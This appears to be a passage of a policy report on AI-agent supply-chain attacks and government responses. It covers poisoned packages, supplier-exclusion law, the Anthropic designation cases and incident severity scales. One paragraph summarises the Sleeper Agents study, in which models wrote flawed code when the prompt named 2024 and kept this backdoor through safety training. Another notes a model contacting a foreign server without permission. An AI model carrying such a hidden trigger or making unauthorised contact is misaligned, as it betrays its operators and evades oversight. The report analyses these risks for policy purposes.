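TeamPCP sells what it steals, so a foreign intelligence service could buy a batch of keys and pick out the few that belong to defence contractors. The theft would be an ordinary crime, but the later use would be espionage, and anyone who closed the case after identifying the thief would miss it. This seems the best of the four arguments, because it holds even if criminals carried out every attack recorded so far.

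Victims can revoke stolen keys without an intelligence agency's help, but this works only if they find out in time and the intruder has not already found another way in. After the Nx attack, an intruder used a stolen token to create a new administrator role in one company's cloud. Cancelling the token would not have removed that role. A utility or contractor in that position needs somebody to search its network, perhaps repeatedly, for what the intruder left behind. The argument therefore supports special help for vital targets from the start, and a wider response once there is evidence that a state is using the keys.

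The national-security case is still an argument about what could happen. No one used keys stolen from an agent to sabotage infrastructure in any of the incidents described earlier.

### What only a state can do

PyPI can quarantine a package, but it can't intercept the attackers' messages, freeze their money or complain to their government. When the attacker is a foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of any court, a company can only keep repairing the damage. Joyce told the subcommittee that nobody defending critical infrastructure should have to face nation states alone. She suggested grants to pay for expertise, though her argument could justify far stronger government powers.

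The intelligence part of this argument is solid. On 26 August 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a 36-page advisory. The NSA said in its announcement that the group had built distributed platforms for breaking into networks in the United States and abroad. Secrecy is one of the main worries about putting security agencies in charge, but in this case three of them published what they knew and marked the advisory as free for anyone to share.

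Deterrence has a poorer record, though states may be the only ones able to deter a state attacker. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China in April that he remembered optimism around the meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, when China seemed ready to give up cyberespionage for commercial gain. He now hears less optimism about such restraint, and he listed later intrusions, including the theft of US government personnel records and Volt Typhoon. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of more may not deter it.

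This argument is entirely about attackers, and even for them it doesn't settle which agency should lead the response. In November 2025 the House passed a bill to set up a task force on state-sponsored threats led by CISA and the FBI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). The bill's supporters evidently thought a civilian agency and a law-enforcement agency could lead the response to a foreign government.

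### The order on frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), two days before Joyce testified. The order is the closest thing in these debates to an official American position on AI and national security, and it divides the work between security and civilian agencies.

The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. This review is voluntary, and the order rules out reading that section as a licensing scheme. The Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, leads a clearinghouse that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing patches. CISA protects civilian federal systems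 and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The attorney general prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order thus leaves break-ins by criminals to prosecutors, even though it is written around national security. It has no provision on poisoned packages or tool servers. Its clearinghouse deals with vulnerabilities, and tallydesk 2.4.1 had no flaw to patch, so it is unclear whether the clearinghouse would have handled that case.

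Joyce welcomed the order, but another witness, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that nothing in it stops the government from using early access to find flaws and keep them for surveillance (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He cited EternalBlue, a flaw that the NSA discovered and foreign states later exploited. The objection also applies to compromised tools, because an agency that learned of a malicious tool server inside a foreign ministry might prefer to leave it running, even though an American hospital could be using the same server.

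Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a company that secures AI-written code, told the subcommittee that attackers mostly exploit types of flaws that have been known for decades, and that defenders don't need frontier models to fix the easy ones. He wanted Congress to fund a multi-billion-dollar non-profit to repair and maintain critical open-source software. Such a non-profit would help a volunteer like Mira more than anything in the order would.

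### Chinese models and the distrusted supplier

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, made the fullest official case for worrying about suppliers on 20 November 2026. They asked why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and what risks this created. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) described an inquiry into where the models came from, how their makers trained them and how companies obtained them.

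In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compared these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expected models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

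Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a bill of materials for AI, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. According to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the White House was considering a milder plan to make companies name their Chinese models on their websites, in the hope that embarrassment would stop them using the models without a ban.

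At its strongest, the chairmen's argument is that a hostile supplier doesn't need to break in. A model maker under government orders could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, and the file would still carry the maker's genuine signature. The chairmen found that such models' behaviour and security could differ in ways ordinary tests might miss. This extends the argument about keys that keep their value, because a foreign government with influence over a supplier may already have the access that a thief has to steal.

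Evidence that any supplier has done this is thin. Cantwell and Rounds cited a test by the AI company Cohere in which a Qwen model, made by China's Alibaba, tried to contact a server in China without permission, but they conceded that this did not establish malice. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models by harvesting their answers on a huge scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The copying harms American developers, but it doesn't show that the resulting models will act against the people who run them, and the government's awareness of it doesn't show that the government controls the companies.

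Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, estimated that one Chinese model would take six months to replace. That dependence is real, but a holiday-rental assistant is far less critical than a power grid.

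The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) claims that decisions by Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". This moves from a concern about who supplies the models to a claim about which systems are at risk. The proposed bar on Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure is easier to defend, because it applies only when a distrusted supplier's model is used in a vital system. Neither the claim nor the proposed bar addresses the poisoned packages of 2025 and 2026, most of which came through trusted suppliers that attackers had compromised.

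### Acting before the proof arrives

Most compromises meet none of the three triggers when somebody first notices them. The people who found the malicious LiteLLM release saw a package stealing passwords. They could not have known whether a spy had published it or whether a utility had installed it. If security agencies may step in only for threats to the state, it seems they should not have stepped in here.

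Defenders of the national-security view reply that waiting for proof uses up the time available to act. The Nx attack supports them. An intruder was in one company's cloud three days after the theft, and Google still describes the attackers who compromised Nx as unknown. A rule requiring officials to identify a state attacker before responding would have kept them from responding at all. The House chairmen made the same point about Huawei, where the response came years after the warning.

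How much early action is justified depends on the time it takes and the harm it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign service is behind one poisoned package in fifty. Treating every case as a possible state attack then produces 49 false alarms for each real one, which is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in the real case outweighs the time and harm involved in the false alarms. An intelligence analyst might need an hour to compare the malware's web address with classified records, so the 49 false alarms would take about a week of one person's time. Keeping each compromise quiet for a week to watch the attacker would do far more harm, because it would leave the users of 49 other products exposed to ordinary thieves.

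The triggers also become known at different times. A company can find out who made its model before anything goes wrong, if it keeps the kind of inventory the House chairmen recommend. A utility with good logs can tell within hours or days whether it ran a poisoned tool. Identifying the attacker may take months, or may never happen. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let security agencies check their records and help vital operators on the first day, but not to impose sanctions, which are no use until the attacker is known.

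## National-security powers to exclude suppliers, and their legal limits

American officials have three main powers to exclude a technology supplier. Two govern what federal agencies and their contractors buy, and the third also covers private sales. All three depend on a judgment about risk, so officials can use them before any attack. The biggest test of the two procurement powers so far involved an AI company whose software nobody had tampered with.

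### Section 3252 and the military's sensitive systems

In 2010 Congress worried that the globalisation of the technology industry had left the US military open to attack through the equipment it bought. It passed what is now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the secretary of defence exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons, command forces or process intelligence.

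The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the procedure for excluding a supplier. The secretary consults procurement officials, and the department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The secretary must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Congressional committees must receive an explanation of which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they were inadequate.

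The statute doesn't give the supplier a hearing first, and it lets the secretary withhold some of the reasons. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, presumed that Congress left out the usual hearing because most adversaries are foreign and have no constitutional right to one. The ban covers only technology for national security systems, including some equipment that contractors need for their work on them. It doesn't stop other agencies from buying from the supplier, and it gives the secretary no authority over contractors' unrelated business.

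### FASCSA and ordinary government technology

FASCSA, the 2018 procurement act, gave a similar power to the head of every federal agency and extended it to ordinary information technology. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals described the procedure under section 4713 of title 41 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding, and then makes the same two written findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures. If an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action, the agency head can act first and give notice as soon as practicable afterwards.

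The agency can then refuse to give the supplier contracts and can stop its contractors from using the supplier for the agency's work. The supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it. FASCSA also set up a council of agencies that can recommend orders covering all civilian, defence or intelligence agencies.

### The Commerce rules and the ban on Kaspersky

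The Commerce Department can stop a private hospital or bank from buying a product, which neither procurement power would do. A 2019 executive order, based on the president's emergency economic powers, lets the commerce secretary prohibit technology deals with companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department's list of adversaries has included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The secretary has to consult other agencies and find that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The company receives an initial decision and has 30 days to contest it or propose safeguards. It can sue if the final decision goes against it.

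In June 2024 the department issued its first final ban under these rules, against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and it constantly installs updates from its maker. The department concluded that the Russian government could use Kaspersky to collect customers' data, send them malicious updates or withhold updates they needed, and that no safeguard short of a ban would be enough. It did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of these things to an American customer. The company complained that the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns.

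Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. In September Kaspersky moved its American customers to UltraAV, another company's product, and many found that the Kaspersky program had removed itself and installed UltraAV without prompting them. The handover was lawful, but it relied on the same access that had worried the department.

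An AI agent with broad permissions and self-updating tools gives its suppliers comparable access. If the White House wanted to ban the Chinese models that worried the House chairmen, rather than only shame companies into dropping them, these rules would be the obvious way to reach private users.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 | Commerce rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of defence | Head of any federal agency | Secretary of commerce |
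| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" | A company with ties to a listed foreign government |
| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available | Secretary can accept safeguards instead of a ban |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice under the statute | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent | Before the final decision |
| Court review | Ordinary federal courts | D.C. Circuit only | Ordinary federal courts |
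| Reach | National security systems | The agency's technology purchases, and contractors' work for it | Private sales as well |

### "An adversary" and "any person"

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. FASCSA's definition covers acts by "any person", adds "extract data" to the list, and uses "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

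Both definitions also require that the act would surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise harm the system. The last category is worded as "otherwise degrade" in section 3252 and "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA.

Congress already had the narrower wording "an adversary" in section 3252 but used "any person" in FASCSA, which suggests that it wanted FASCSA to cover more people. However, "sabotage" and "maliciously" appear in both laws. When a list of hostile acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate", judges often take the last item to be hostile too. On that reading, an openly stated limit on how customers may use a product is not a supply chain risk, though it might be if "manipulate" only means "control".

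Both statutes also require the finding about less intrusive measures, which is roughly the necessity step of the proportionality test. If the definition of risk is broad, the limits on the power to exclude suppliers depend more on this finding.

### A contract dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The defence department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select and attack targets by itself.

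That autumn the department, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. The department objected that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

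On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

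Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that the department made separate designations under section 3252 and FASCSA. Because only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA exclusion, the company had to sue in two courts. The department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The California judgment

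Judge Lin vacated the section 3252 designation on 27 August. She held that the section is directed at covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. The department had argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press made sabotage more likely. The judge found no evidence to support inferring a risk of sabotage from stubborn bargaining.

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. The judge answered that many defence technology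 suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that the department tests each version before using it.

Her answer on testing depended on the record in this case, where the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. The worry is reasonable in general. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the same worry applies to every AI supplier, so it doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

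The designation also failed on procedure. The department asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but it discussed none in its records or its letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The judge pointed out that the department could have stopped buying Claude. The government's best reply was that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that concern in his memo, and ordinary rules on barring contractors appeared to cover subcontractors too.

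The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company a chance to respond. She relied partly on the fact that Michael wrote the memo after Hegseth had announced the result, and that he emailed Anthropic on the day it received the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She also vacated Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

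Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic an adversary.

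### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

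The judges in California and Washington interpreted similar events very differently. Judge Lin's record included refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, but the record showed no attempt to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection.

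The Washington majority did not need to find bad intent, because its test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that "manipulate" could simply mean to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" could simply mean to decline to grant something. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes this reasoning.

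Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She relied on the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress meant FASCSA for "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product, not merely at risk of doing so.

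Her objection seems right about the consequences, whichever reading of the text is better. Nearly every software company controls what its product does and enforces some licence terms, so if motive is irrelevant, the definition rules out few of them and the finding about less intrusive measures becomes the main limit. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

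At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the department had skipped milder measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that the department could simply have stopped doing business with the company. The urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the department gave itself to remove Claude, though replacing software in use takes time.

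The majority rejected the due-process claim because the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the motive for the parallel designation, and the different wording of the two statutes can't explain that disagreement.

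Part of the explanation is how far each court deferred to the government. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. Just Security argued that courts have strong reasons to defer if the department decides Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but that punishing a company for its advocacy is different. That distinction is sensible, but judges must still determine which of the two happened.

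Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which are normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond before designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

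### How far the exclusion reaches in practice

The California judgment did not affect the FASCSA exclusion, so contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the department. They can legally use it elsewhere, but some may decide that keeping that use separate from their department work is not worth the trouble. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

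Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, described contracting offices that used different wording when asking companies to certify compliance, so a company could not assume that its answer for one contract would do for another. This could matter a lot for a widely used tool server, because a large contractor might find it easier to ban the server everywhere than to trace which agents use it on defence work, especially if the agents choose their own tools.

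### What the rulings leave open about hacked software

Neither court was ruling on a supply-chain compromise. The department had said it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and Judge Lin noted that the department did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. The rulings concern how broadly the government can apply the label "supply chain risk", what process a domestic company is entitled to, and how closely judges will check the government's reasons. They do not decide whether an agency may exclude a supplier because an outsider compromised its product.

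FASCSA allows agencies to delay notice in urgent cases, and Judge Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before the supplier responds. One of her examples was a suspected terrorist group that could move its money if warned. A poisoned release that is still sending out credentials would justify haste far better than months of argument over contract terms. The agency would still have to explain afterwards why it needed to exclude the supplier when it could have blocked the release.

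### The European Union

Under the EU treaties, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The French or German government can therefore decide that a supplier is too dangerous for its army or intelligence service. EU law places more limits on governments when they impose duties on private companies.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case at the EU's Court of Justice, a French digital-rights group and others challenged national rules that made telecoms and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the rules were meant to protect national security. The court disagreed because the rules put obligations on companies, and a state cannot escape EU law just by citing national security.

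The court accepted that national security can justify more intrusive measures than fighting even serious crime. Threats to national security are those, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. A government facing a serious threat of this kind that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and make a binding decision.

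*La Quadrature du Net* was about surveillance, so applying it to suppliers takes some inference. If judges took the same approach, a government would have to show evidence of a serious threat before using exceptional powers against a private company. The secret copying of emails through postmark-mcp would fall far short of that standard, though a foreign intelligence service's use of a shared tool to enter several power grids would probably meet it.

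In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency took a milder step than a ban and publicly warned people to replace Kaspersky's products. A higher administrative court in Münster refused to stop the warning. The judges reasoned that antivirus software needs such deep access that a lack of trust in its maker can itself be a security vulnerability under German law. That reasoning blurs the useful distinction between a flaw in a product and distrust of its supplier, but it let the agency warn the public without forcing anyone to stop using the product.

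The European Commission wants member states to treat high-risk suppliers more uniformly. Its 2020 recommendations on 5G networks were voluntary, and by June 2023 only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. In January 2026 it proposed replacing the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, the Commission could identify countries that pose serious "non-technical" risks to technology supply chains, for example because their governments can pressure companies. The EU could then restrict suppliers from those countries in the most important systems of critical sectors. Mobile network operators would have to phase out key components from high-risk suppliers within 36 months.

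The Commission based the proposal on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, since the EU has no general power over national security. Huawei objected that judging suppliers by their country, without evidence about their products, would violate the principles of fairness, non-discrimination and proportionality. The objection has some force, although the Commission is trying to prevent pressure on suppliers that might leave no evidence in a product until somebody applied it. Because the proposal's rules on high-risk countries target that pressure, they would do little to stop an attacker who had stolen the account of an honest supplier in Paris or Warsaw. The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 already deal with that sort of failure.

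### When the supplier is honest

The American definitions could cover tallydesk, the fictional tool server whose maintainer, Mira, lost her account to an attacker. Neither definition requires the supplier to be the wrongdoer. Under FASCSA, "any person" includes the attacker, and "extract data" describes what version 2.4.1 did. The attack seems to fit even Henderson's narrower reading, because the attacker acted maliciously and by deception.

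Section 3252 is harder to apply in the first days, when nobody knows who the attacker is. The defence department's 2012 instructions for the law refer to foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements", and it is unclear whether these include an ordinary thief. The Commerce rules would not apply unless Mira had ties to a listed country. Even then, the Commerce department might not use them, since its 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian software in connected cars exempts most open-source code.

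The practical problems are worse. An exclusion applies to a supplier, but the danger here is one release. Barring Mira would also bar the clean version before the attack and the repaired version after it. Agencies could instead block version 2.4.1 and revoke their keys, so an official would struggle to justify a finding that no less intrusive measure was available. A procurement ban also has little effect when the supplier gives her software away. An agency could tell contractors not to use tallydesk, but they could comply only if they knew their agents had installed it.

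Excluding a supplier is also slow. PyPI quarantined the poisoned LiteLLM releases within hours, while the defence department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. The Kaspersky ban needed more than three months to take full effect, and it came seven years after the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products. Those timetables may suit a supplier that could become dangerous one day, but they are too slow to stop malware that steals a password as soon as it runs.

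The government's response to the Russian attack through SolarWinds' software suggests a better way to treat an honest supplier. In December 2020, CISA used its ordinary authority over civilian agencies' security to order them to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day. It later let agencies run updated versions under certain conditions. CISA could act within hours because its order covered particular software on particular networks and did not depend on whether SolarWinds was loyal. FASCSA was already in force, but in 2026 Anthropic's lawyer still called its exclusion power "never-before-used", according to Courthouse News.

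Exclusion makes more sense when the supplier itself is deceptive. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in xz, a free compression tool found on many Linux computers. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years, become a trusted maintainer and then added the backdoor. As far as anyone knows, no outsider had stolen Jia Tan's account, so distrust of the maintainer was justified. But banning Jia Tan would have achieved little, because the person behind the name could have started again under a new one.

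A company that sells to the government is easier to exclude, and sometimes an agency should exclude it even if it is innocent. An intruder may still control the company's build system, or the company's managers may refuse to say what happened, and buying another release would then be reckless. But the agency only needs to keep the product out until the company proves it has removed the intruder. The agency can usually do this by blocking updates and pausing work under the contract, without formally declaring the company a national-security risk.

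## The case for grading each incident by severity

On the third view, officials first treat every compromise as ordinary cybersecurity and block the bad release. They bring in national-security bodies only if the effects pass a stated threshold, so they don't have to identify the attacker before deciding who leads the response. Registries, regulators and the police handle most poisoned packages, which leaves intelligence agencies free for the few that endanger a country.

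Nobody seems to have developed this view in detail for AI agents. Its best support is that governments already grade cyber incidents, mainly to decide where to send a limited number of responders. The United States, Britain and China use scales with several levels, while the EU has a single threshold for a crisis.

### The American threshold

President Obama issued Directive 41 in July 2016 to set out how federal agencies coordinate after an attack. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) says existing policies can handle "the vast majority of cyber incidents". It reserves special arrangements for a "significant cyber incident", one likely to cause demonstrable harm to American security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. A group of related incidents also qualifies if together they are likely to cause such harm.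 Because the test is likely harm, officials can apply it before the damage is complete.

The directive divides the response into three parts. The FBI leads the "threat response", which includes collecting evidence, identifying the attacker, linking related incidents and finding other victims. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect and restore their systems and working out who else is at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. In a significant incident, the three normally meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include companies. The group must form if the incident affects an operator that the government has listed because its failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

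This is less of a handover than the third view suggests. Every incident, however small, involves all three kinds of work, so intelligence officers may be involved from the first day. The White House put the FBI in charge of investigating significant incidents because they often involve "at least the possibility" of a foreign state, so the FBI doesn't have to wait for proof of one. The directive leaves every agency's legal powers unchanged. Crossing the threshold brings in more people, and more senior ones, but it doesn't authorise sanctions or the exclusion of a supplier.

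Officials formed a coordination group within days of the disclosure of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020. In January the group said that about 18,000 customers had received the malicious update, and that the intruders had gone further at a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies. It called the attack "likely Russian in origin". The government did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April, four months after the joint response began.

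Directive 41 still appears to be in force. PYMNTS relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to review and perhaps revise it alongside a new cyber strategy. The president replaced two older directives on national security systems in June 2026, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026), but Directive 41 was not one of them. The national response plan that fills in the directive's details also dates from 2016. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) was only a draft for public comment.

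### Levels 0 to 5 and the scoring formula

The White House released a one-page severity schema with the directive, according to Carlton Fields' *Cyber Update*. The schema has six levels, and an incident at level 3 or above counts as significant.

| Level | Name | Harm to public health, safety, security, the economy, foreign relations or liberties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to infrastructure services on a wide scale, the government's stability or American lives |
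| 4 | Severe | Significant harm is likely |
| 3 | High | Demonstrable harm is likely |
| 2 | Medium | Harm is possible |
| 1 | Low | Harm is unlikely |
| 0 | Baseline | Harm is highly unlikely, or the event is trivial or unconfirmed |

NASEO's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* compares these levels with the federal scale for physical disasters, which is numbered in the opposite order, so a level 5 cyber incident matches a level 1 disaster. Britain also ranks its worst cyber incidents as 1, which could cause confusion when two governments discuss the same attack.

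CISA uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System to place an incident on the American scale. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in 2017, a civilian federal agency has one hour to notify CISA after its security team identifies an incident. CISA then has an hour to send back a rating. Everyone else reports voluntarily under these guidelines. The rating combines eight factors:

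- functional impact, or how badly the victim's services suffer;
- information impact, or what kind of information the attacker took or damaged;
- recoverability, or whether the victim can predict how long recovery will take, and needs outside help;
- the location of the activity, on seven levels from the outer edge of a business network to safety systems such as fire suppression;
- the observed activity, which runs from preparing an attack to causing an effect;
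- the type of attacker, if known;
- cross-sector dependency, a weighting based on how sectors rely on one another;
- potential impact, or the effect on the country if the victim lost all service.

CISA's analysts assess the last three themselves. Cyber Policy Portal's *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the calculation as a weighted average that gives a score between 0 and 100. Each possible answer has a score, and each factor has a weight. CISA multiplies the two, adds up the results for all eight factors and rescales the total:

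$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i s_i - m}{M - m}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of factor $i$, $s_i$ is the score for the chosen answer, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest possible totals.

Outsiders can follow this method but can't reproduce CISA's grades. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, the official demo of the formula, uses made-up settings instead of the ones used internally.

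Averaging can also hide a single alarming fact. If all eight factors had equal weight, to take an illustrative case, moving one from its lowest value to its highest would add only 12.5 points. An intruder who had reached a power station's safety system but had not yet changed anything would score high on location and potential impact, and perhaps low on most of the rest. CISA could reduce this problem by giving those two factors more weight, but the public can't tell whether it has.

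### Britain's six categories

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) grades incidents by written definitions, with no published formula. Its *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out the framework, which has been in use since 2018 and ranges from a national crisis to an attack on one person.

| Category | What qualifies | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, national emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or an effect on national security, with deaths or severe economic or social consequences | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating technical work |
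| 2, highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
| 3, significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4, substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
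| 5, moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Regional or local police |
| 6, localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so moving an incident from category 5 to category 3 passes the lead from the police to part of an intelligence agency. But the NCSC mostly helps the victim by giving advice and holding meetings. The British arrangement is good evidence that a government can give a security agency the lead without using exceptional powers.

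The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* leaves grading to the NCSC and law enforcement rather than the victim, and doesn't give public bodies the full definitions of the grades. The scale is in regular use. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* reported that the NCSC's incident team handled 429 attacks in a year, of which 204 were nationally significant and 18 highly significant.

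### The EU's crisis threshold and China's four levels

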